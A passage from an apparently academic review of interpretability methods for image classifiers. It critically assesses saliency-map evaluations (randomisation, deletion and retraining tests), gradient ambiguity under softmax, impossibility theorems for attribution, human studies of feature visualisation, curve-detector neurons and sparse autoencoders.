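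On 200 ImageNet photographs, the affected methods produced nearly identical heatmaps for the correct class and a random one. Of the tested methods that modify the rules of backpropagation, only DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, depended properly on the later layers. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM don't have this problem because they don't alter those rules.

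Sixt and colleagues also corrected an earlier result, confirming that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code had kept guided backpropagation's heatmaps identical even when the early layers were random. With the bug fixed, the heatmaps do change when those layers are randomised. This agrees with Nie and colleagues' experiments, in which guided backpropagation reproduced every detail of the photograph for a random VGG-16 but left out much of the background for a trained one.

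### Disputes about the randomisation tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the results depend on the task. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, and similar heatmaps would then be correct. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks for which they knew what the heatmap ought to highlight. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both heatmaps looked different from a random network's.

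In another task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The trained network's heatmap covered only the espresso, while a random network's covered both halves. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation.

This conclusion seems too generous to guided backpropagation. The evidence for it is a set of example heatmaps for networks trained on different tasks, and such networks can differ in their early layers as well as their late ones. Nie and colleagues kept VGG-16's trained convolutional layers, randomised the layers above them, and got almost the same guided heatmap as before. The two results are compatible if guided backpropagation reflects what the early layers pass on but not how the late layers use it. Such a heatmap may mark where the espresso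 is in an image, but it can't show why the network classified it as espresso rather than tea.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the measure of similarity. SSIM, an index of structural similarity that many of these studies use, compares two images patch by patch. Apart from small constants, one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2},$$

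where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is about zero as well. A program that ignored the network and filled every heatmap with fresh random noise would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks also look much like noise, which may be partly why they do so well. A low similarity can mean that a heatmap follows the network closely, or merely that it is noisy.

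Binder and colleagues also object to starting the randomisation at the output. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the higher layers can't either, so a faithful heatmap should mark the grass as unimportant both before and after randomisation. Strongly active regions are also likely to stay important. If the activations in one region are at least ten times as large as those in another region of the same size, their formula gives only about a 3% chance that random weights will make the weaker region contribute more to a neuron. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may barely affect the output. For ResNet-34, the logits before and after such a change correlated strongly, so the heatmap should have stayed similar too.

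Most of these researchers helped to develop LRP, which does badly on randomisation tests, but their mathematical points hold whichever method they favour. They don't reject the requirement that an explanation should respond to the network's parameters, but they recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. They suggest that starting the randomisation at the input might be more informative, because it removes the strongly activated features that otherwise survive.

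*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of the test intended to fix its problems. One uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the scores. The other randomises all the weights at once and measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes, so it needs no similarity measure or choice of layer order. An earlier paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, 2023), reports that both versions make the scores more reliable. But the second version might still score guided backpropagation too highly. That method's heatmap contains more of the photograph's detail for a random VGG-16 than for a trained one, so it could well become more complex after randomisation without depending on the class.

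By 2025, randomisation had become a routine check, and researchers sometimes conclude too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the weights of a new classifier layer by layer, starting at the output, and finds low correlations between the heatmaps from before and after. According to the paper, this suggests that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The low correlations show that the heatmaps depend on the weights, but not that they highlight the right regions.

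Researchers can't check a heatmap against the correct one, because for ordinary tasks nobody knows what the correct one looks like. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue that agreement between methods isn't enough either, because all the methods may be wrong in the same way. They argue that each method must first give consistent explanations of related cases. For example, several of the methods that Sixt and colleagues examined pass back only positive values, so they might agree with one another while all ignoring the final layers.

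### Deleting pixels and training again

In a deletion test, the evaluator leaves the network unchanged, removes the pixels with the highest attributions from the photograph, often by painting them black, and records how far the class probability falls. Suppose a classifier gives the class "elephant" a probability of 0.9. If removing the top tenth of the pixels according to one heatmap lowers it to 0.3, and removing the top tenth according to another lowers it only to 0.7, the first heatmap does better on the test. Evaluators usually repeat this with larger and larger fractions, plot the probability against the fraction removed, and use the area under the curve as the score, so lower is better.

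This test is valid only if the heatmap represents the effect of removing parts of a single photograph. A gradient heatmap represents the effect of small changes, so it can be perfectly accurate and still score poorly. Binder and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When they replaced the hottest patches with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation and the LRP variants do much worse on the test that scrambles the network's weights.

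This may not be a real contradiction, because most ImageNet photographs show a single object, and blurring that object will lower the probability of the correct class. A method that finds the object will do well even if it would highlight the same pixels for any other class. Such a method would probably do worse on a photograph of an elephant beside a rhinoceros.

A more basic objection is that deletion creates images unlike any in the classifier's training data, such as an elephant with black patches. The probability may fall because the patches disrupt the classification, not because the classifier relied on the pixels they replaced. Blurring is less conspicuous, but a photograph with thirty blurred patches is still unusual. Binder and colleagues accept this weakness but point out that randomisation has a similar one, since it tests a scrambled network that nobody would use.

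Hooker and colleagues proposed a retraining test, ROAR, to deal with the objection. They delete the hottest pixels from the images, train a network from scratch on the damaged images, and measure its accuracy. Because this network was trained on damaged images, a fall in accuracy should mean that the deleted pixels carried useful information. According to Sixt and colleagues, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did equally badly on this test, and worse than choosing pixels at random.

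Training a new network after deleting the highlighted pixels can give a faithful heatmap a bad score. Suppose elephants in the training photographs always have both a trunk and tusks, and the original network uses only the trunk. A faithful heatmap highlights the trunk. Once the trunk is deleted from the images, the new network learns to recognise elephants by their tusks and its accuracy hardly falls, so the heatmap scores badly. The test therefore measures how well a heatmap locates information in the images that some network could learn to use, rather than the information the original network uses.

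The shape of the deleted area can also reveal what was in the image. If a heatmap follows the outline of an elephant, deleting its hottest pixels leaves an elephant-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognise. This might partly explain why some methods did worse than random deletion, which leaves no such shape.

### The same probabilities with different gradients

Even a gradient heatmap that passes every randomisation test may depend on something that has no effect on the classifier's decisions. Srinivas and Fleuret noticed this problem in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020). It follows from the way softmax turns logits into probabilities. Take any function $g(x)$ of the photograph and add it to every logit, so that $\tilde S_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x)$. The new probability of class $c$ is

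$$\tilde p_c = \frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{S_k}} = p_c.$$

The factor $e^g$ cancels out, so the two classifiers give every photograph exactly the same probabilities. But their logit gradients differ:

$$\frac{\partial \tilde S_c}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} + \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}.$$

Suppose a classifier distinguishes only between elephants and rhinoceroses, and measures the amount of trunk $t$, horn $h$ and grey skin $k$ in a photograph. Its logits are $2t$ for "elephant" and $2h$ for "rhinoceros". A second classifier has the logits $2t + 3k$ and $2h + 3k$. Both always give the same answer with the same confidence. But in a gradient heatmap of the "elephant" logit, the trunk is hottest and the skin is blank for the first classifier, while the skin is hotter than the trunk for the second.

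Whether one of these heatmaps is misleading depends on what it is meant to show. The second classifier's heatmap accurately shows its logit, which does rise with grey skin, but it is misleading about what the classifier's answers depend on, because more grey skin never makes "elephant" any more probable. The usual training procedure doesn't settle the question, since it scores a classifier by its probabilities, which $g$ doesn't change.

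Explaining the probability avoids the problem, but "dog" can then become more probable just because "cat" has become less so, which is why Simonyan and colleagues used logits. If $g$ makes no difference to any answer, though, there may be no fact about how strongly the classifier favours "dog" apart from the alternatives. Subtracting the average of all the logits from each of them before taking the gradient also removes $g$. Duede's kind of saliency, which uses the gradient of the loss, isn't affected either if the loss depends only on the probabilities, as the usual loss for classifiers does.

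People can also manipulate heatmaps deliberately, so a reassuring heatmap is weak evidence about a network whose developers have a reason to mislead.

### What no attribution can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what readers can infer from some feature attributions. The theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in score from the baseline, and linear if the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of each model's attributions. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, which averages each input's effect over the possible orders of adding the inputs. The theorems also require the set of possible models to include ones that behave very differently near the input in question, as neural networks can.

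A model with a single input is enough to illustrate the problem. The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1.

| Score | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | Attribution | Effect of raising $x$ slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | The score rises |
| $2x - x^2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | The score barely changes |
| $3x - 2x^2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | The score falls |

Completeness forces all three attributions to be 1, so nobody can tell from the attribution which way the score would move. The theorems extend this to many inputs and show that, in the worst case, any rule for reading the attributions does no better than guessing. For example, if a rule is guaranteed to detect at least 80% of the cases in which raising an input would raise the score, there are also models for which raising the input wouldn't raise the score but the rule gives a false alarm at least 80% of the time.

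Each of these attributions correctly gives the change in score from the baseline. The theorems concern how the model would behave if the input were different, and they show that a comparison with the baseline needn't help predict that. They don't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete and directly describes the effect of small changes. They also concern the worst case, and a trained network may well behave more predictably than the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating the question precisely and then testing the model on altered inputs. For the three models in the table, a single evaluation at 1.1 would be enough.

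### Why an elephant, and why not a rhinoceros?

The classifier with grey skin in both logits gives different answers to two reasonable questions. If someone asks why it gave "elephant" a high logit, the skin is part of the answer. If someone asks why it chose "elephant" over "rhinoceros", the skin is irrelevant, because

$$S_{\text{elephant}} - S_{\text{rhinoceros}} = (2t + 3k) - (2h + 3k) = 2t - 2h.$$

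The difference between two logits is also the same for both classifiers, since any shared function $g$ cancels out. A heatmap of this difference would therefore avoid the problem that Srinivas and Fleuret identified.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) builds an evaluation framework around this distinction. A pointwise heatmap explains a class on its own, while a contrastive heatmap explains why the classifier preferred that class to an alternative. Either kind can concern a single class, such as "sports car", or a group, such as all cars. Elisha and colleagues argue that existing tests mostly evaluate pointwise heatmaps for single classes, so a heatmap that correctly leaves shared features blank may score poorly.

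They propose four new scores, all based on deletion. For the question "why class $P$ and not class $Q$?", they black out from 10% to 90% of the pixels, starting with the hottest in the contrastive heatmap, and calculate

$$\mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\big[\,p_Q(x_\alpha) - p_P(x_\alpha)\,\big],$$

where $x_\alpha$ is the photograph without the hottest fraction $\alpha$ of its pixels, and AUC is the area under the curve. The score is high if deletion makes the classifier switch to the alternative. For the elephant, deleting the trunk should do this, while deleting the skin shouldn't. The other scores apply the same idea to a class against the rest of its group, to a group on its own, and to one group against another.

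They tested five methods on convolutional networks and five on vision transformers, using three sets of photographs. They count ten methods, although one of them, iterated integrated attributions (IIA), appears in both groups. These are the results for ImageNet, rounded to one decimal place, where higher is better:

| Network and method | This class, not that one | This class, not the rest of its group | This group | This group, not that one |
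|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | | | | |
| IIA | 25.1 | 5.4 | 46.2 | 36.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.6 | 4.5 | 42.6 | 32.5 |
| Score-CAM | 22.1 | 4.4 | 41.7 | 31.6 |
| SHAP | 15.9 | 3.3 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.5 | 2.7 | 27.6 | 23.5 |
| **ViT-Base** | | | | |
| IIA | 20.1 | 4.5 | 39.2 | 29.7 |
| Transformer Attribution | 18.5 | 4.1 | 37.2 | 27.1 |
| Generic Attention Explainability | 18.2 | 4.0 | 36.6 | 26.7 |
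| Attention Rollout | 14.7 | 3.2 | 30.2 | 22.5 |
| Grad-CAM for transformers | 12.5 | 2.7 | 26.8 | 20.6 |

IIA, which extends integrated gradients to a network's inner layers, came first in every column. Three of its inventors also helped create the framework, so an independent comparison would be welcome. Elisha and colleagues had to adapt several methods to answer contrastive questions, which may have lowered those methods' scores. IIA came only third on CDROP, an older contrastive score. They conclude that CDROP is flawed, but the result could equally mean that IIA is worse at contrastive explanation than one would infer from the new scores.

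They also conclude that groups are easier to explain than single classes, because the scores in the group columns are higher. But the group scores don't seem comparable with the single-class scores. A group's score is the average fall in probability across its classes. Probabilities add up to at most 1 and every group has at least five classes, so the average fall can't exceed 20 percentage points, and scores of 46 must be on some other scale.

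The new scores share the main weakness of other deletion tests, since they rely on photographs with large black areas, which are unfamiliar to the networks. Elisha and colleagues found the same trends with blurring and random noise. The black colour itself is therefore less likely to explain the trends, but photographs with blurred or noisy holes are unfamiliar to the networks too.

To explain why a classifier chose "sports car" and not another car, their general recipe for contrasts subtracts the sum of the other cars' scores from the score for "sports car". If the scores are logits and there are nine other cars, a function $g$ shared by all the logits doesn't cancel out, because $g - 9g = -8g$. The heatmap can then again highlight something that has no effect on the classifier's answers. Subtracting the average of the nine logits instead of their sum would solve this.

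The rankings of heatmap methods change with the question, which may be the most useful result for interpreting heatmaps. Integrated gradients did better than SHAP on an ordinary deletion test with ResNet-50 and ImageNet (18.45 against 20.29, where lower is better), but SHAP did better on all four of the new scores. Calling one of these methods "more faithful" is therefore incomplete without saying what the heatmaps were supposed to explain.

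## Does a feature visualisation show what its unit responds to?

If a feature visualisation shows viewers what a unit responds to, they should be able to predict how strongly the unit will respond to new photographs. For example, if the images for unit 143 show a viewer that it responds to fur, she should expect a photograph of a spaniel to activate it more than one of a teapot. If she mistakenly concludes that it responds to eyes, she may overestimate its response to a frog. Researchers can measure how often viewers predict correctly by running the network on the same photographs.

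### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the first such experiments on inner units in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used GoogLeNet and Olah's method of feature visualisation. In the main task, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that produced low activation. They then chose which of two new photographs would also activate the channel strongly. One photograph was among those that activated the channel most out of 50,000, and the other was among those that activated it least.

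Ten people who knew this type of network judged 45 channels. They were right 82% of the time with feature visualisations as reference images and 92% of the time with photographs, which were included only as a baseline. They were also more confident with photographs than with visualisations, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. The visualisations still clearly helped, because without any reference images people were close to the 50% they would have got by guessing.

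In a second experiment, 13 of the 23 participants had no experience with such networks, and they did about as well as the experts. Participants answered correctly 73% of the time with one photograph and 64% with one visualisation. With nine images, accuracy rose to 91% for photographs and 72% for visualisations, so extra photographs helped more than extra visualisations.

One could object that the test favours photographs unfairly, because participants are making predictions about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images, and that researchers had presented it as a strength that the visualisations don't depend on the dataset. This reply seems right if the question is what a unit responds to in ordinary use. It is less convincing for studying how an attacker could fool the network, because the relevant images then aren't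 ordinary photographs.

The averages also hide large differences between channels. For one channel, four of the ten participants chose correctly with visualisations and nine with photographs. For another it was the other way round. A visualisation can therefore show something that the most strongly activating photographs obscure.

### Covering part of a photograph

According to *Feature Visualization*, optimisation has the advantage of separating what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. Photographs of dogs' eyes usually include the rest of the face, so they can't show whether a unit needs the whole face to activate. A synthetic image that contains only eyes might show this.

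Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, placing a square patch where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel strongly. Someone who knows that the channel responds to eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

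They recruited 323 people online and gave each of them one type of reference image or none. The types were visualisations, photographs, a mixture of the two, and photographs blurred except for the most important patch.

| Task | No reference images | Feature visualisations | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, first experiment | Close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
| The same task, second experiment, nine images of each kind | Not tested | 72% | 91% |
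| Choose between two covered copies | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

The visualisations helped participants slightly, but no more than photographs did, and the mixed and blurred images helped about as much. Participants without reference images still did better than chance, presumably because people can guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the sky. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object would have been correct 63% of the time.

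Carelessness among participants doesn't explain the low scores, because two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher. The size of the patches might explain part of the result. A patch of 90 by 90 pixels can cover both a dog's eyes and much of its muzzle, and a viewer who knows which of them matters then has no advantage. Smaller or irregular patches might have favoured the visualisations, but this experiment gives no evidence that visualisations are better than photographs at showing what causes a unit to respond.

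### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

GoogLeNet dates from 2014 and is small by current standards. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether larger networks are easier to interpret. They might be, since a network with more units may not have to use one unit for several purposes. The study repeated the two-photograph task for 767 units from nine networks and collected over 130,000 responses. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets contained between about one million and 400 million images.

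None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as reference images, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Visualisations were always less helpful than photographs, and tended to be least helpful for the most accurate classifiers. The visualisation method may explain part of this, because researchers had developed most of its settings for GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted the number of steps and the pressure for diversity for each network, but not all the other settings. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples had clearly more helpful visualisations than an ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the earlier observation that networks trained this way produce more legible images.

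A follow-up experiment made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. Participants judged photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the most extreme ones. These photographs still activate the unit more than 99 out of 100 others do, but people who relied on visualisations did little better than chance. Performance with photographs fell sharply too. This result seems more damaging than the comparison between networks, because it suggests that the 82% in the first experiment depended on asking only about the very top and bottom of each unit's range.

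### A unit with two peaks

Optimisation looks for the highest activation, and a unit's highest activation may be unlike most of its others. Here is a made-up unit that responds to three kinds of photograph:

| Main content | Photographs in 10,000 | Activation | Share of the unit's total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | 20 | 10 | 10% |
| Front of a car | 100 | 8 | 40% |
| Grass | 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
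| Anything else | 8,880 | 0 | 0% |

The unit's activation has two peaks, one at 10 for cats' faces and one at 8 for cars. A search that finds the higher peak produces an image of a cat's face. A second unit that responds only to cats' faces would have the same visualisation. A viewer would correctly predict from the image that a cat activates the first unit more than a teapot does, but would have no reason to predict the same of a car. The image accounts for only a tenth of what the unit passes on to later layers.

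Diverse optimisation might also find the car, but it wouldn't show that cars contribute four times as much as cats. It probably wouldn't find the grass, because the search can nearly always find an input with an activation above 1. The response to grass may still matter if later layers add up weak responses from many units.

A real example is the GoogLeNet unit whose diverse visualisations showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, are confident that it isn't detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) reports a related discrepancy in an image generator that works in many small steps. One unit's strongest visualisation came from a step at which it was less often among the most active.

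Several peaks could also explain why people did so badly with less extreme photographs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel argued against this because the units' activations form a smooth distribution without separate humps. But a smooth distribution doesn't show that photographs at different activation levels have similar content. If the cats and cars in the example varied in size and clarity, their activations would overlap and the humps would disappear.

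The peak may also lie far outside the range of natural images. Borowski and colleagues found that their visualisations activated channels about ten times as strongly as the best photographs. When they stopped optimising at the activation level that photographs reach, the images were pale and showed almost nothing recognisable. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports the same effect in a model that predicts brain activity. An optimised image activated the model's version of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. The paper cautions that the model isn't treating the image as a face in any everyday sense.

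### What a maximum can guarantee

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues prove a theorem about this problem. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that takes an image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that the optimisation works perfectly and that the viewer gets the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both activation values. She may use any rule $D$ to turn these into a prediction $D(x)$ for every other image $x$.

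One rule is to ignore the images and always predict the midpoint between the two activations. It can never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem says that no other rule is guaranteed to do better. For every rule and every unit $f$, there is another possible unit $f'$ with the same highest and lowest images and activations, for which

$$\max_x \big|f'(x) - D(x)\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

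The viewer can't even be sure of predicting whether an activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range. This holds for neural networks in general. Knowing that the network has been fitted to training data doesn't help, nor does knowing that the function is convex or that it only rises as its inputs rise.

A case with two pixels shows how little the extremes reveal. Compare

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x_1, x_2) = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2.$$

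$f$ and $g$ both have their lowest value, 0, when both pixels are black and their highest value, 1, when both are white, so their visualisations are identical. If only the first pixel is white, $f$ is 0.9 and $g$ is 0.1. The visualisation shows that both pixels should be bright but not which one matters more.

Geirhos and colleagues find that a visualisation is guaranteed to show how a unit responds only under strong assumptions. It is enough if the unit's function is constant, or if it is a straight line with a single input. If the viewer knows that activations change very slowly from one image to the next, she can at least tell whether an activation is nearer the top or the bottom of its range.

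The theorem favours the visualisation in some ways, such as by assuming that it finds the true maximum, which real searches rarely do. Other assumptions count against the visualisation. The theorem is about the worst possible unit and the worst prediction over all images, including noise patterns that no camera would record. It also assumes that the viewer sees only one maximum and one minimum, rather than a diverse set, and has no photographs to compare them with. It therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that people predict some responses correctly. Real units are probably more orderly than the worst case, but a viewer needs evidence of that from somewhere other than the visualisation.

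### The route through the network

*Don't trust your eyes* also reports an experiment on an ordinary, unmodified GoogLeNet. If a visualisation for "cat" shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate many of the same inner units as photographs of cats do. The researchers used output units because everyone knows which class each of them is for. At every layer they measured how well the activations for two images correlate, and compared three averages: $s_{\text{same}}$ for two photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{diff}}$ for photographs of different classes, and $s_{\text{vis}}$ for a photograph and a visualisation of its class. They then rescaled the result:

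$$r = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

Suppose the three averages at some layer are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.32. Then $r$ is 0.1, and the visualisation of a cat is only slightly more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza is. If $r$ were 1, the visualisation would be as similar to a photograph of a cat as another photograph of a cat is.

The score was around 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The researchers would have accepted low scores in the earliest layers, where a visualisation may differ from photographs in colour and fine patterns. But the scores stayed low in layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects. The researchers conclude that the visualisations reach the output unit by a different route from natural images and don't explain how the network processes those images.

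The conclusion may be somewhat too strong. Photographs of cats and pizzas share properties such as blurred backgrounds and natural light simply because they are photographs. A visualisation lacks these properties, which lowers its correlation with every photograph. A score of 0 might therefore combine a real similarity to cats with a general dissimilarity to photographs. Comparing photographs of cats with visualisations of other classes would help to separate the two. The experiment also covers only one network, one method and the output units. Still, anyone who believes that the network processes the visualisation and the photographs along the same path has to explain the low scores.

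Because people can manipulate feature visualisations, Geirhos and colleagues advise outside auditors not to rely on them. They still suggest using the method to explore a network and form hypotheses about it, but not to confirm those hypotheses.

### Curve detectors

Many researchers who use feature visualisation treat the images as hypotheses to check by other means. Their most thorough example is a family of ten neurons in an early layer of GoogLeNet that appear to detect curves, each at a different angle. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) focus on one of these, neuron 379. Its visualisations show curves every time, even with diverse optimisation. They ask whether these extreme images are representative of the neuron's behaviour, and use other evidence to answer the question.

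They started with photographs, which activated the neuron in about 11% of cases, mostly weakly. Many of the photographs that activated it most were of clocks, so someone who looked only at those might have called it a clock detector. Without knowing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong angle, and unrelated images. The strongest activations came reliably from curves. When the researchers weighted each activation by how often it occurs, as in the last column of the table above, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

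That leaves 45% for images that Cammarata didn't classify as either. The researchers attribute this to labelling errors and noise. They support this explanation with images that show which units in the previous layer contributed to the activation, and many of these reveal faint curves that he had missed. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many units in the previous layer respond to lines and curves, so images made from them may contain curves even if the original images don't.

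The next two checks were more independent. When the researchers rotated photographs, the activation of one neuron gradually fell while that of the neuron for the next angle rose. Together, the neurons' tuning curves, which plot activation against angle, cover nearly the whole circle. The researchers also drew simple curves by computer and varied their angle and radius. Some of these drawings activated the neuron by 24 standard deviations more than an average photograph, and they had about the same angle and curvature as the visualisation. Sharp corners had much less effect. So the prediction a viewer would make from the visualisation was correct for images that resemble it only in the curve.

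The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in angle or radius sometimes altered the activation by several standard deviations, so the neuron is less stable than its neat visualisation suggests.

Other aspects of the visualisation needed separate checks. The two sides of the curve have opposite hues, and the neuron does respond more strongly when the colour changes at the edge, but it doesn't much matter which colours they are. Short lines also stick out from the curve like the teeth of a comb. These do increase the neuron's response, but only slightly, and nobody is sure why.

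The last checks concern the weights. Olah and colleagues trace how the neurons combine simpler line and curve detectors from earlier layers, and how later units use these neurons to detect circles and spirals. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues set the weights of artificial versions of the neurons by hand, and these respond to drawn curves roughly as the originals do. This is the strongest evidence, because they could hardly have built a working copy if they had misunderstood what the neurons do.

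Checking a neuron's responses to photographs can also correct a first impression. Neuron 406 in the next layer looked like another curve detector, but it had puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant.

The case shows that feature visualisation can lead to a correct and well-tested account of a unit, but not how often it does. Curves are easy to draw and measure, whereas nobody can vary "dog's head" so neatly along two axes. The researchers expected to spend a week on the ten neurons but spent months, although they say they understood the basics at first glance. GoogLeNet has about seven thousand units, so nobody has had time to do more than glance at most of them.

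### Newer methods, transformers and sparse autoencoders

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) responds to these problems by searching for an image whose inner activations are distributed like those of real photographs, instead of maximising a unit's activation. The reference images for an output unit are photographs of its class, and those for an inner unit are the patches of photographs that activate it most. Suppose that a channel's activations at four positions in the reference images, sorted from highest to lowest, are typically 9, 1, 0 and 0. An image that repeats the same pattern at every position might give 9, 9, 8 and 8. The two sorted lists differ by 0, 8, 8 and 8, so the search moves away from repetition. Sorting discards the positions, so they don't affect the comparison.

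The method works on both convolutional networks and vision transformers, and people in the researchers' user study found its images easier to understand. But matching photographs makes the image a kind of summary of them, with the same risk of including things that merely accompany the cause of the unit's response. To reduce this risk, Görgün and colleagues give less weight to activations that don't contribute to the unit. They calculate the contributions with layer-wise relevance propagation, and some versions of that technique don't reflect what later layers do. The images would also probably do well on Geirhos's comparison of layers, because the method directly matches activations in some of those layers. A good score would therefore be weaker evidence in the method's favour than it would be for a method that doesn't match those activations.

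Vision transformers have been difficult to visualise. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel left synthetic images of them out of their study because they thought one step of the available procedure was hard to justify. More recent work, such as that of Zhu and Cangelosi, includes such images. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) adds a useful control by making the same kind of images for a transformer with random weights. The comparison is meant to confirm that the patterns come from what the networks have learned. Even if it does, the images wouldn't tell a viewer how any unit responds to a new photograph.

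Sparse autoencoders should make a unit's maximum more representative of what it responds to if they split a neuron that has several peaks into units that have one peak each. In GoogLeNet, they have produced curve detectors for angles that were missing among the neurons. *SALVE* uses the usual penalties and random transformations to make images of such units, so the doubts about priors apply here too. Weak activations can also remain a problem, as critics of the "Golden Gate Bridge" unit pointed out.

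A visualisation can correctly show what a unit responds to without showing how the network uses that unit. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a coherent set of top-activating photographs may not establish that a unit affects the classifier's behaviour. A unit could respond to propellers without any later layer using it. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats these units as sources of hypotheses, to be tested by changing their activations and observing the output. If turning down the "propeller" unit makes the classifier confuse propeller planes with jets, that is much better evidence that the classifier uses the unit than a convincing image of a propeller.

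### Samples, pictures or illustrations?

A feature visualisation is an example of what activates a unit very strongly, which may be quite different from what the unit ordinarily responds to. The two-peaked unit and the sharp fall in performance at the 99th percentile are both evidence against treating the image as representative of the unit's ordinary responses. Photographs chosen from several levels of activation would be more representative, and the curve studies used them for that purpose.

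Reading a feature visualisation as a picture of a feature can help people predict what a unit responds to. People who saw curves, fur or stripes in the visualisations used them to make correct predictions about photographs, and experts had no clear advantage over people who had never seen such images before. But what a viewer recognises in the image is still only a guess about the unit. The visualisations of neurons 379 and 406 both looked like curves, and that interpretation was correct for neuron 379 but misleading for neuron 406, a difference that viewers could not have detected from the images alone.

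Offert and Bell's word "illustration" suits an image that accompanies an account already supported by other evidence, as the curves do in *Curve Detectors*. It suits an untested visualisation less well. Such an image may help a researcher guess what the unit responds to, but the researcher would still need to test that guess against other evidence.

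## Do viewers read heatmaps correctly?

Brain scans with coloured patches were common before heatmaps of neural networks, and philosophers have studied how people misinterpret the scans. In *Are Neuroimages Like Photographs of the Brain?*, Roskies (2007) assumes, without testing it, that non-specialists see such an image as something like a photograph of brain activity, and she argues that this comparison is misleading.

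### From blood flow to coloured patches

Roskies discusses three features that make photographs good evidence. Photographs share visible properties with their subjects, such as colour. They depend causally on the scene, and people know roughly which changes to the scene would alter the picture. Viewers can also interpret them without knowing what the photographer believed.

Images from functional MRI (fMRI) don't share the first feature, because brain activity has no colour. They do depend causally on brain activity, but even specialists don't know exactly which differences in activity would leave the image unchanged. For example, activity that excites other neurons and activity that inhibits them both raise the signal. Viewers also can't interpret the images without knowing what the researchers assumed and did.

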